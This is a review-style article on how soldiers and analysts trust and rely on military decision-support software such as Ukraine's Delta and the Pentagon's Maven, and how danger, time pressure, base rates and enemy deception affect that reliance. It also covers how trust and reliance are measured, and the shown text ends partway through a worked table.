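# Trust in autonomous military decision-support systems and the effect of operational threat

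## The analyst's task, the systems and the meaning of trust and threat

Threat assessment means judging whether a person, object or force is hostile, what it can do and what it is likely to do. Soldiers have long done this using radar screens, photographs and radio reports. Increasingly, they use decision-support systems, software that processes information and offers a classification, warning or recommendation, which a person may accept or reject. Psychologists, engineers and political scientists study how far people follow such software, whether they follow it when they should, and how danger changes both. Their evidence comes from experiments, questionnaires and records of real operations.

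Digi24's *Delta, cea mai puternică armă a Ucrainei*, a Romanian summary of a New York Times report, and Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Hé lộ vũ khí uy lực nhất của Ukraine*, a Vietnamese account of the same events, describe how soldiers in eastern Ukraine use the software. In an underground command post, they watch live video from reconnaissance drones. Coloured frames on the video mark Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue, and anything hard to identify as friend or foe in orange. One frame flashes red to mark a Russian soldier, who is running among trees. The duty officer types in the man's coordinates, and a diamond appears on a digital map that every unit nearby can see. Within minutes three strike drones are in the air. The first misses, and the officer sends the location and the video of the strike to drone crews in two other units so that they can continue.

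The software is Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, and it is used twice in this chain. It marks the figure with a colour before the officer has formed a view, and once he accepts the colour, it sends his decision to everyone in the area. Before Delta, the same information went by radio, and targets often disappeared while the artillery waited for it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Секрет українських перемог*. Between Delta's two steps, the officer has only a short task: he looks at a red frame and agrees. He would type the same coordinates whether he had studied the footage closely or only noticed the colour. In a larger headquarters, an analyst would do this task and pass the result to a commander, who would then depend on both the analyst and the frame.

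The frame also gives only part of the answer. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, distinguishes puzzles, which new information can solve, from mysteries, which depend on human behaviour and may have no answer an analyst can know. Whether the shape under a tree is a howitzer is a puzzle, but whether a running man is attacking, fleeing or trying to surrender is closer to a mystery that a colour does not resolve.

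Analysts want software chiefly because drones, satellites, radars and intercepts deliver more information than people can read, too fast for anyone to easily check how true each item is. But experienced people under pressure tend to recognise a situation as like one they have met before and imagine how the same response would turn out now, rather than weigh options one by one as a computer might. Software that works differently can fit poorly with this habit, and Dstl reports that some analysts felt as though they were babysitting "a narrow-minded genius".

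### The systems in use in 2026

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a programme begun in 2017 to label drone imagery. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that it become a program of record, which secures its long-term funding, according to a Reuters report reprinted in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes how it works, partly from Palantir's own demonstrations. Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources and draws yellow boxes round possible targets and blue outlines round friendly forces and no-strike zones. Its AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which weapon to send against which target.

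A Pentagon official told a conference that about 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 used it by September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The official linked the growth to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. Not all of these people assess threats, since Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, as Edwards (2026) notes in *Cameron Stanley*.

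Delta does similar work for Ukraine. It combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images and passes targets to thousands of drones. An officer who clicks on a target, marked by a red diamond, can see when it was first spotted, how often Ukrainian units have attacked it and which ones. RBC-Ukraine reports that commanders credit Delta with cutting the time from detection to strike from about 20 minutes to between three and five. Delta's developers have also built SPECTR, a chatbot-like assistant for planning attacks. Germany is set to be the first NATO country to use Delta, though without access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*).

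During 2026 the American military also spread language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little prompting) across its networks. *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026), from the U.S. Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense), announced deals with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks. Maven's users already worked with language models. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that by September the Pentagon had moved Maven off Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms, and that users were trying OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

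MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* describes Agent Network, launched in June, as a common network of agents that analyse operational data and recommend courses of action. The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the U.S. Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The GenAI.mil platform has over 1.7 million users. Unlike Agent Network, it serves unclassified office work, and officials do not intend its models for combat, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

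The figures that officials and developers give for these systems mostly measure speed and volume. Harper reports that the Pentagon's chief AI officer said Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* advertises detection of Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds. How much trust a system deserves depends on its errors, which neither figure measures.

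Anyone studying reliance can usefully sort these tools by what happens if the operator does nothing. When a tool only flags, like the coloured frames in Delta or the yellow boxes in Maven, nothing follows until someone decides on an action. A tool that recommends, like the Asset Tasking Recommender, also supplies the action, but a person must approve it. In their automatic modes, some air and missile defence systems engage an incoming missile without waiting for approval, while an operator watches and can break off the engagement. Here the operator is "on the loop" rather than "in the loop", terms that Mayer (2023) sets out in *Trusting machine intelligence*. Strictly speaking, this is no longer decision support, since the operator does not have to accept anything. An operator who hesitates is therefore relying completely on an automatic system, but withholding reliance from a system that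 only recommends.

Palantir says that people select and approve Maven's targets, and the Department of War says the same of Agent Network. These assurances cover who gives the order, but not how much judgment that person exercised first. A commentary in War on the Rocks cites research showing that a human in the loop provides little protection when the screen's design pushes users to defer to the system. A menu of options can also steer a commander who feels entirely in charge, because the commander never sees the options that the software left out. Mayer adds that trust accumulates in layers, so a commander who accepts a recommended strike has also accepted the sensor processing behind it.

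The division of work between people and systems also changes over time. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that the command has people check all the work of its new agents, but reviews daily and weekly which tasks the agents could do alone.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is a person's attitude that a system will help them reach a goal when they are uncertain and stand to lose something. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines it a little more narrowly, as confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and in its ability to accomplish defined tasks. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, or on the absence of output.

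The attitude of trust shapes the behaviour of reliance, but each can occur without the other. For example, an intelligence officer may be convinced that a classifier recognises armoured vehicles better than she does. If her orders require a second source before any strike, she sets the classification aside until one arrives, so she trusts the system without relying on it. An air-defence operator may rely on software he does not trust. He has watched it mislabel aircraft all week, but when it labels a fast contact hostile and he has forty seconds to act and no other sensor, he fires.

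The number of users is weak evidence of trust, because people who are ordered to use software will use it whatever they think of it. Military Times reports that the US Navy ordered its organisations to move to GenAI.mil by the end of April 2026, and one official told Vincent that staff must run a product through AI at least once before bringing it in.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the task and conditions at hand. War on the Rocks describes a trial at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system drew up courses of action in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of theirs were viable. But the vendor had cleaned and standardised the data beforehand, and one operator called the output an "80 percent solution". Someone who expected 97 percent in a real headquarters with patchy intelligence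 would probably trust the tool too much. The same caution applies to a German unit that adopts Delta because of its record in Ukraine, and to a Maven user whose screen looks the same as last month but whose system now runs on a different language model.

Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. A single instance of either doesn't prove that a person's trust was poorly calibrated. Suppose a classifier is right 95 times in 100, and its user cannot check it and would do worse alone. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the user should follow it every time, even though this will lead to an error five times in 100. Researchers therefore look for patterns over many decisions, and the formal measures of calibration build on these patterns.

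Automation bias, one such pattern, is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself, or to miss what the machine did not flag. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the usual division into two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the user acts on wrong advice, as the duty officer would if the red frame marked a Ukrainian soldier and he sent the coordinates anyway. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because no alert came, as when a man crawling under foliage gets no frame and nobody in the command post notices him, although he is on the screen.

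Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is at least as good as the alternative. It is harder to establish than underreliance, because an analyst who wrongly overrules the software may just be stubborn and would have overruled a colleague too. To separate the two, an experimenter has to give similar advice under different labels. Kahn and colleagues did this with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and a comparison group of civilians. Each person made a first identification in a hypothetical targeting task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. Such experiments measure the switch rate, the share of cases in which a person changes a first judgement after receiving advice that disagrees with it. Whether a high switch rate is good or bad depends on how often the advice was right.

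As Kahn and colleagues point out, algorithm aversion and automation bias are also separate traits rather than two ends of one scale, so a person without automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms.

Transparency is how much a system shows of its data, reasoning and uncertainty. Designers use it to try to help users tell good output from bad. Delta's orange frame is a modest example because it shows the officer that the classification is in doubt but not why.

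### The five parts of operational threat

Operational threat is the danger of the setting in which people use a system. It has five parts: danger to oneself or one's unit, the consequences of an error, time pressure and workload, the share of contacts that are hostile, and enemy deception. These often occur together in the field, but there is no reason to expect them all to affect trust in the same way.

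The personal danger a user faces depends on where the user is. If a duty officer near the front misses a threat, it may kill him or his unit, whereas an analyst looking at a similar box on a similar screen a continent away is not in that danger.

That distant analyst may still make deadly errors. Wrongly classifying a target as hostile can kill civilians or friendly troops, and so can missing an attacker. An analyst who mainly fears hitting a civilian has reason to demand more evidence before accepting a "hostile" label. The same analyst has reason to act on less evidence if the greater fear is letting a missile through. High stakes alone therefore do not predict whether an analyst will rely on the system more or less.

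Time pressure and workload limit how much anyone can check. The head of the agency that then oversaw Maven said it could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. Tom's Hardware also cites a report that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the output of one that needed 2,000 in the Iraq war. The two figures describe different occasions, but if 20 people split the review of 1,000 recommendations an hour evenly and took no breaks, each would have 72 seconds per recommendation.

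The base rate is the share of all contacts that are hostile before any evidence on a particular one is seen. It changes what a warning is worth even when the software stays exactly the same. Take an invented classifier that flags 95 percent of hostile contacts and also, wrongly, 5 percent of harmless ones, and give it 10,000 contacts in a heavily contested sector and 10,000 in a quiet one:

| Base rate | Contacts flagged | Share of flagged contacts that are hostile | Share of unflagged contacts that are hostile |
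| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5,000 | 95% | 1 in 20 |
| 1% | 590 | 16% | about 1 in 1,900 |

In the quiet sector, 100 contacts are hostile and the classifier catches 95 of them, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about five in six flags are false. In the contested sector, a flag is nearly always right, but an unflagged contact is much more likely to be hostile than in the quiet sector. A well-calibrated operator moving from the quiet sector to the contested one should therefore trust flags more and the absence of a flag less. A study that records only whether "trust in the system" rose or fell would miss that the two should change in opposite directions.

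Enemy deception lowers the reliability of the system itself. An adversary can do this without touching the software, by feeding it decoy formations and spoofed signals, as War on the Rocks notes. The deception works best on staff who are used to deferring to the system. Konaev and colleagues describe a laboratory case in which researchers altered pixels in a picture of a turtle, invisibly to the human eye, and an algorithm misclassified it as a gun. Trust that once matched the system's reliability can therefore become too high, even though the user has done nothing differently and the display shows no fault. Several failures of such systems in war involved more than one of the five parts at once.

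Studies usually vary only one aspect of threat. Controlled studies with military personnel are hard to arrange. Dstl observes that few personnel are free to take part and that the resulting samples may be too small for statistical significance. Researchers also cannot deliberately expose participants to enemy fire. In a laboratory, they can shorten a deadline or add a second task. In a survey experiment, randomly chosen groups read different versions of a scenario and then make a decision or give a rating. The researchers can vary the scenario by raising the number of civilians near an imaginary target. They may describe the change as "threat" in both kinds of study, although a shorter deadline tests the effect of time pressure and the added civilians test the effect of the harm an error would cause.

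## Why threat could raise trust or lower it: the theories

Most of the concepts used to study how danger affects a person's trust in a machine come from three models. These were developed with offices, process plants and cockpits in mind rather than battlefields, so their implications for threat have to be inferred, and none of them are simple.

### Trust weighed against risk

The oldest model comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. This willingness depends on a person's general inclination to trust, on how capable and well-meaning the other party seems, and on whether it seems to follow principles the person finds acceptable.

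Willingness exposes a person to harm only when they act on it, for example when a manager hands an important account to a subordinate. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the risk they perceive in the situation, and act only if the trust is greater. The perceived risk excludes the other party's qualities, because those already count towards trust. For the duty officer using Delta, the risk would include the chance that Ukrainian troops are in the same wood, but not how often the coloured frames are wrong.

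Suppose his trust in the frames is 6 on a ten-point scale and the risk of acting on one is 4, so he sends the coordinates. Then he hears that a Ukrainian patrol has lost its way nearby. The risk rises to 7 and he holds back, although his trust in the software hasn't changed. The rule predicts that a growing threat will reduce reliance without changing trust, and only among people whose trust lies between the old and new levels of risk. An experiment would count against it if reliance rose, or if it fell just as much among people with very high trust. A fall in rated trust would be harder to interpret, because Mayer and colleagues also hold that a change of context can alter how able the other party seems.

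In some theories, monitoring a system is a way to avoid the risk of relying on it. On this view, an officer who replays the footage before accepting a red-frame classification has not fully relied on the system, so danger may lead officers to check more well before any of them rejects a classification.

Something similar happened on a series of Canadian test flights. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of data from a two-seat aeroplane that could fly itself while a pilot supervised. The crew saw little risk while the aeroplane taxied. During take-off, the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengages the autopilot, and the crew felt they needed the most trust during landing. The flights illustrate the rule but are a weak test of it, because only two pilots and three engineers took part, they rated their trust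 afterwards from recordings, and the danger was a crash rather than an enemy. Pilots sometimes took over during taxiing because the autopilot drove too gently, which Wang and colleagues also describe as a rise in the threshold. If impatience can raise the threshold as well as danger, the rule can explain almost any takeover after the event.

The rule also fits war badly because it assumes that declining to trust is safe. The manager can always handle the account personally, but an air-defence operator who disregards a "hostile" label may die if the label was right. Mayer and colleagues acknowledge that the available alternatives matter and that people without any may cooperate with someone they distrust. But their rule compares trust only with the risk of acting on it. When not acting on it is also dangerous, a greater threat raises both risks, and the rule no longer predicts whether reliance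 will rise or fall.

It is also unclear whether the model covers software, because Mayer and colleagues restrict it to parties that seem to act of their own will. They write that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. A classifier seems to act of its own will more than the weather does, but less than a human subordinate does.

### Trust matched to the machine

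Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, extend the idea to machines. They accept that automation has no intentions of its own, but argue that it embodies those of its designers. They replace ability, integrity and good will as the bases of trust with performance (what the machine does and how reliably), process (whether its way of working suits the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for the purpose its designers intended).

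Threat can undermine each of these separately. Jamming degrades performance. A new enemy tactic can make the process unsuitable even if the machine still does well on old footage. If a unit under attack uses a tool built to find tanks to look for infantry, it is using the tool outside its purpose. Trust that rests on only one of the three can be fragile, so an operator who knows only that the machine has been right lately may have little reason to keep trusting it after a run of errors.

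Lee and See also explain why trust and reliance can differ. Beliefs about the machine produce trust, and trust produces an intention to rely on it, but circumstances determine whether the operator acts on that intention. For example, an operator may intend to use a system but not have time to switch it on. Threat can therefore affect behaviour by changing what the operator thinks of the machine, or by changing only what the operator is able to do.

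Their account of calibration also includes resolution and specificity, in addition to the match between trust and reliability. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An analyst whose trust has low specificity over time will rate a classifier as she did last month, even if the enemy has since begun jamming its sensors. One whose trust has low functional specificity will hold a single opinion of the whole system, even if it recognises vehicles well and people poorly.

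The model suggests that trust will follow the evidence less closely under threat, but does not imply that it will rise or fall. Lee and See describe three ways in which people form trust: by working it out from the evidence, by category (this is a certified system, and certified systems work) and by feeling. Working it out takes the most mental effort. Feeling guides what people do when rules do not apply or when they lack the capacity to calculate, and people whose attention is overloaded tend to interpret new behaviour through old ideas. An experimenter could test this by lowering a detector's accuracy halfway through a session, without telling the participants, while half of them work under strain. If the strained participants adjusted their trust as quickly as the others, that would be evidence against this part of the theory.

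### Trust in layers

Hoff and Bashir published a third model in 2015, building on Lee and See. As *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (2024) summarises it, trust in automation has three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as task difficulty, workload and risk, and on the person's self-confidence, expertise and mood. Learned trust comes from experience of how the system performs. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), which applies the model to programmers' tools, splits learned trust into what people believe before they use a system, perhaps from its reputation, and what they learn while using it.

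Danger would affect the situational layer immediately, but the learned layer only through what happens afterwards. Researchers could use the model to tell these effects apart, since they should last for different lengths of time. If a crew relies on its radar software more during a missile alert and returns to normal an hour later, the situation was probably responsible. If the change outlasts the alert, the crew has probably learned something, rightly or wrongly, from how the software performed.

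What people learn about a system's reliability may depend on the order of its successes and failures as well as on its average performance. Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024, *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*) had 80 people search a grid online alongside simulated agents of varying ability, with no threat involved. They suggest that people may give extra weight to recent performance. If so, a few false alarms just before an attack could affect trust more than a month of good performance.

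The layered model's weakness is that it includes risk as an influence on trust without predicting whether risk raises or lowers it. Researchers can therefore attribute either a rise or a fall in trust under danger to the situational layer. Wang and colleagues, who applied this and other models to their flights, concluded that lists of factors help to interpret behaviour but cannot yet produce detailed quantitative predictions. Testable predictions require examining the specific mechanisms by which danger might affect trust.

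### Reasons to rely more

Fear and overload may narrow attention, so that an operator takes in less of the scene. On a screen like Delta's, the operator is likely to keep noticing whatever has a coloured frame. For everything else, the operator relies on the absence of a frame without having decided to. Danger should then mostly increase the number of hostile contacts that both the machine and the operator miss. If operators under strain overlook flagged contacts as often as unflagged ones, they are performing worse, but the machine has not gained influence over them.

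Lack of time works differently, because the operator may know that the output needs checking. With only a few seconds to decide, they must accept or reject it on sight. Shorter deadlines should then make people accept more advice, both right and wrong. They should have little effect on people who can check the output at a glance, so an equal increase among people who can and cannot do this would suggest another cause. If time pressure makes operators hesitate instead, its effect on reliance depends on whether the system acts without them.

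*Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) reports that operators with a very high workload are likely to rely on an automated assistant even if they don't trust it. If that holds in combat, reliance should rise with workload while ratings of trust don't change.

Workload could also reduce reliance on an aid, because consulting the aid and judging whether to believe it takes effort. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) suggests this "cognitive overhead" as a reason why students choosing a route for a simulated convoy trusted an automated map less when they felt more heavily loaded. The study measured the students' sense of workload but did not vary it, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the two views could be reconciled, because workload should increase reliance on advice that appears unasked beside a contact and reduce reliance on advice that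 the operator has to open and question. The reconciliation would fail if the effort of consulting the aid made no difference.

An operator may also follow the machine to share the blame for a possible mistake. An analyst who accepts an approved system's recommendation can say afterwards that she followed procedure, and this protection matters more when a mistake could lead to an inquiry. But it is unclear how much blame people think a machine can share. Lee and See discuss an experiment in which participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand a pump over to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person but was actually the same controller. Their decisions to hand over followed different patterns in the two cases, perhaps because they felt that they shared responsibility with a human partner but not with a machine.

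To test the blame mechanism, an experimenter could hold the danger constant and tell only some participants that nobody will hold them responsible for errors made on the system's advice. Those participants should follow the advice more than the others do. If they don't, blame probably doesn't drive reliance.

### Reasons to rely less

Fear of a grave error should lower trust only in advice that could lead to that error. An officer worried about killing civilians has reason to doubt a "hostile" label but no new reason to doubt a "harmless" one. If adding civilians to a scenario makes people reject both labels more often, they are reacting to the machine in general rather than to the error they say they fear. Survey experiments that vary civilian harm can help distinguish these reactions, provided the machine sometimes advises against a strike.

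Personal accountability works against the appeal of shared blame. An officer who must explain each decision to a superior in person has a motive to examine the evidence herself. If accountability makes people more careful, they should reject more of the machine's wrong advice and still accept most of its right advice. If they reject both equally, accountability has only made them defensive. Both motives may operate in the same headquarters, where following the system protects a junior analyst from blame but exposes the commander who signs the order.

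Some people prefer what they can see and hear directly. Lee and See quote a boiler operator from Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces. He used to judge the furnace by its sound and the colour of the fire, but now worked from a screen. "I feel uncomfortable being away from these sights and smells," he said. Pilots on the Canadian flights showed a similar preference when the crew had to rock the aeroplane on purpose to measure its stability. They accepted larger and faster movements with their own hands on the stick than with the autopilot flying, although they knew the autopilot had finer control.

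If danger strengthens this preference, it should do so only where operators can use their own senses instead. Delta's duty officer has live video and can look at the man inside the frame, whereas a radar operator sees only a symbol for an aircraft 200 kilometres away. If reliance dropped by a similar amount in both cases, that would suggest the senses had little to do with it.

Operators may also suspect that the enemy is feeding the system false signals. Unlike fear of error, this suspicion makes good performance a reason for doubt, because an enemy who has found a weakness may save it for an important moment. A warning about decoys should therefore reduce reliance even before any decoy appears, with a much larger effect on the outputs that decoys can falsify than on the rest. If a warning about decoy tanks made operators as doubtful of the system's weather data as of its tank detections,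 it would have produced general distrust.

Several of these mechanisms could act at once, and they might cancel out. If an experiment raises "danger" and average reliance does not change, there may be no effects or two strong effects in opposite directions. Including both correct and incorrect advice, and both flagged and unflagged contacts, helps to distinguish these possibilities.

### How much reliance the threat justifies

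These predictions concern what people will do. Whether they would be wrong to do it depends on the base rate and on how much harm each kind of error does.

A hypothetical detector flags 90 percent of hostile contacts and 10 percent of harmless ones. In a sector where 2 percent of contacts are hostile, it flags 116 of 1,000 contacts, of which 18 (15.5 percent) are hostile. Of the 884 it doesn't flag, 2 (0.2 percent) are hostile. In a sector where 30 percent are hostile, it flags 340 of 1,000 contacts, of which 270 (79.4 percent) are hostile. Of the 660 it doesn't flag, 30 (4.5 percent) are hostile.

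The operator has to decide whether to raise a warning. If *p* is the probability that the contact is hostile, a warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), because it is wasted whenever the contact is harmless. Staying quiet has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Warning is the better choice when staying quiet would cost more, which is when

*p* > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(miss)]

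The threshold is 50 percent if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and 1/31, or about 3.2 percent, if a miss is 30 times as bad.

| Share of contacts hostile | Machine's output | Probability that the contact is hostile | Errors equally costly | Miss 30 times as costly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Flag | 15.5% | Stay quiet | Warn |
| 2% | No flag | 0.2% | Stay quiet | Stay quiet |
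| 30% | Flag | 79.4% | Warn | Warn |
| 30% | No flag | 4.5% | Stay quiet | Warn |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should ignore the flag in the quiet sector and act on it in the dangerous one. If a miss is much worse, the operator should give a warning for every flag in both sectors. In the dangerous sector, the operator should also give a warning for every unflagged contact, because the 4.5 percent chance that such a contact is a threat is above the threshold.

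Acting on alarms and acting on silence are therefore separate kinds of reliance, and threat can move them in opposite directions. An operator might move from the quiet sector, where misses and false alarms do equal harm, to the dangerous sector, where misses do more, and make the best possible decisions in both. In the quiet sector she never warns, so she agrees with the machine on the 88 percent of contacts it does not flag. In the dangerous sector she always warns, so she agrees with it only on the 34 percent it flags. She has gone from ignoring every flag to heeding every one, and has stopped treating silence as a sign of safety, but a researcher who counted only agreements would conclude that danger had greatly reduced her reliance on the machine.

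Her decisions should change at quite sharp thresholds. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, she should act on a flag once more than 10 percent of contacts are hostile. If a miss is 30 times worse, she should stop treating unflagged contacts as safe once about 23 percent are hostile. In war nobody knows these shares exactly, and two careful officers who estimate them at 20 and 25 percent would treat the same unflagged contact differently. Researchers cannot tell which officer was right unless their experiment gives participants the base rate or asks them to estimate it.

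The harm a mistake does depends on the action as well as the sector. A mistaken warning wastes some attention, while a mistaken strike may kill a family. If a wrong strike is ten times as bad as letting a hostile contact go, an officer should fire only when the probability that the contact is hostile is at least 10/11, or about 91 percent. Even in the dangerous sector, a flagged contact has only a 79.4 percent probability of being hostile, so the same officer can properly raise a warning based on the flag and refuse to fire on it. Fear of a grave error and concern about blame may work in the same way, by changing how bad each mistake seems to the officer without changing his opinion of the machine. They can also lead him to the wrong decision if the error that would end his career is not the one that would do the most harm.

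Deception changes the detector's accuracy, and the effect depends on the type of deception. If 30 percent of contacts are still hostile but decoys raise the share of harmless contacts flagged from 10 to 50 percent, a flagged contact has only a 43.5 percent chance of being hostile. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the operator should then stop acting on flags alone. If the enemy uses camouflage instead, and the detector catches only 50 percent of hostile contacts, flags remain fairly reliable, with 68 percent of flagged contacts hostile. But about one unflagged contact in five is hostile, up from one in 22. An operator who distrusts flagged and unflagged results equally would then overreact to the flags and perhaps underreact to their absence.

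Time pressure can also justify relying more on a system. An analyst who identifies 95% of vehicles correctly when she has two minutes should not defer to a classifier that is right 90% of the time. She should defer to it if a raid leaves her ten seconds and her accuracy drops to 80%.

A change in reliance under threat is therefore not by itself a bias. To establish a bias, a researcher needs to know the base rate, the detector's two error rates and how harmful each mistake is, and then show that people consistently depart from the threshold in the same direction.

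Suppose an operator spends months in the quiet sector, where five flags in six are false. Lee and See report that people respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, so he may become slow to act on flags. If he is still slow after moving to the dangerous sector, where four flags in five are right, his mistake is failing to rely on them more.

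## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers can measure an operator's trust in a detector and his reliance on it by asking him about it, recording what he does with its flags, or recording signals from his body. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) divide measures into these three types, self-report, behaviour and physiology, in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. Questionnaires miss what people do when they are busy, and an operator who has become slow to act on flags may still say that he trusts the detector. Records of behaviour show what people did but not why. Bodily signals can be recorded continuously, but they also change with fear, effort and tiredness, so they are hardest to interpret under operational threat.

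### Questionnaires

Many studies of trust in machines use a 12-item questionnaire that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) describe its development in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*. Jian and colleagues first collected words that people associate with trust and distrust. Participants then rated how closely each word was related to one or the other, for trust in general, trust between people, and trust between people and automated systems. Words that scored high on trust scored low on distrust, so Jian and colleagues treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension.

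Respondents rate 12 items on a seven-point scale. Five items express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the respondent is wary of it. Six express trust, for example that the system is dependable. The last item, on how familiar the respondent is with the system, also counts towards trust. Researchers reverse the five distrust answers, so that a 7 becomes a 1, and add up all 12 answers to get a total.

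The total can hide a difference that matters in war. Suppose one operator answers 5 to every trust item and 3 to every distrust item, for a total of 60. Another operator also totals 60, but he answers 7 to every trust item because the detector has never failed when he used it, and averages 5.8 on the distrust items because he suspects that the enemy has begun to feed it decoys.

Wright and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust are one dimension, using 503 completed questionnaires from 91 people in six US Army studies. Participants in these studies worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment. Factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to answer alike, put the distrust items in one group and the trust items in another. The two groups had a correlation of 0.56 after the distrust answers were reversed. Spain and colleagues had found the same split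 in 2008 with 60 participants. However, the distrust items are the negatively worded ones and come first in the questionnaire, so wording and order may explain part of the split.

Wright and colleagues studied 20 people who had classified passers-by as threats or non-threats with an agent's help. When participants had to fill in gaps in the agent's reasoning, instead of seeing it fill them in, average trust fell from 5.16 to 4.50 and distrust rose from 2.14 to 2.55. This is what we would expect if trust and distrust were opposite ends of a single dimension. Stronger evidence for two dimensions is that people who thought the agent made more errors trusted it less in all four versions of the task, but distrusted it significantly more in only one. The evidence is limited by the small sample, but it is a good reason to report the two scores separately in studies of enemy deception, where a warning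 about decoys might raise suspicion before it changes anyone's opinion of how well the system works.

Some questionnaires measure a person's general tendency to trust machines rather than trust in a particular one. The Adapted Propensity to Trust Questionnaire, for instance, has six items, such as "Generally, I trust automated agents." Researchers give it to participants before they see the system, to find out how much of their later trust comes from this general tendency.

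Researchers give most trust questionnaires after a task or between its parts, when the danger or error has passed. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, argue that this timing makes questionnaires a poor match for behaviour recorded during the task. They add that questionnaires mostly record how trustworthy a system seems, while behaviour also depends on how risky the situation seems, as in the rule that people act only when trust exceeds perceived risk.

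In one study, researchers tried to narrow the gap between reported trust and behaviour by letting participants rate their trust numerically and update the rating at any time. The 28 participants, 11 of whom had served in the military, directed four or eight simulated drones to find and supply survivors of a tornado. The system suggested flight paths, and the suggestions switched between good and poor every three minutes without notice. Participants could inspect a suggestion before deciding, accept one unseen, or reject them all. Behaviour that indicated high trust was more common when people reported high trust. Ratings and behaviour can therefore agree when researchers collect them at the same time and about the same output, at least where participants are in no danger.

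### Behaviour

The simplest behavioural measure is agreement, the share of cases in which a person's final decision matches the system's output. It overstates reliance because it includes cases in which the person would have reached the same answer alone. The switch rate avoids this by measuring how often people who first disagreed with the system change their answer to match it. But it requires a first judgement before the advice appears, which takes time that an air-defence operator may not have. Committing to an answer first may also make people more reluctant to change it.

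Researchers can also record whether people open the evidence behind a classification, how long they look at it, and whether they return to it. People may check less because they trust the system more or because they have no time. Response time is similarly ambiguous, since an operator who has become slow to act on flags may doubt them or have too many of them.

None of these measures shows whether relying on the system was a good idea. For that, researchers need to know the person's first judgement, the advice, the final decision and the truth. They can then calculate two measures of appropriate reliance:

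- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switches to the machine's answer, out of those where the person was first wrong and the machine was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person keeps the first judgement, out of those where the person was right and the machine was wrong.

Suppose an analyst disagrees with a classifier 30 times. In 20 of these cases she is wrong and the classifier is right, and in the other 10 it is the other way round. She then does the same work under threat, with the same mix of cases:

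| | Without threat | Under threat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong first judgements she corrects (RAIR) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Right first judgements she keeps (RSR) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Errors corrected minus errors introduced | 12 − 6 = 6 | 18 − 9 = 9 |
| Switch rate | 18 of 30 (60%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |

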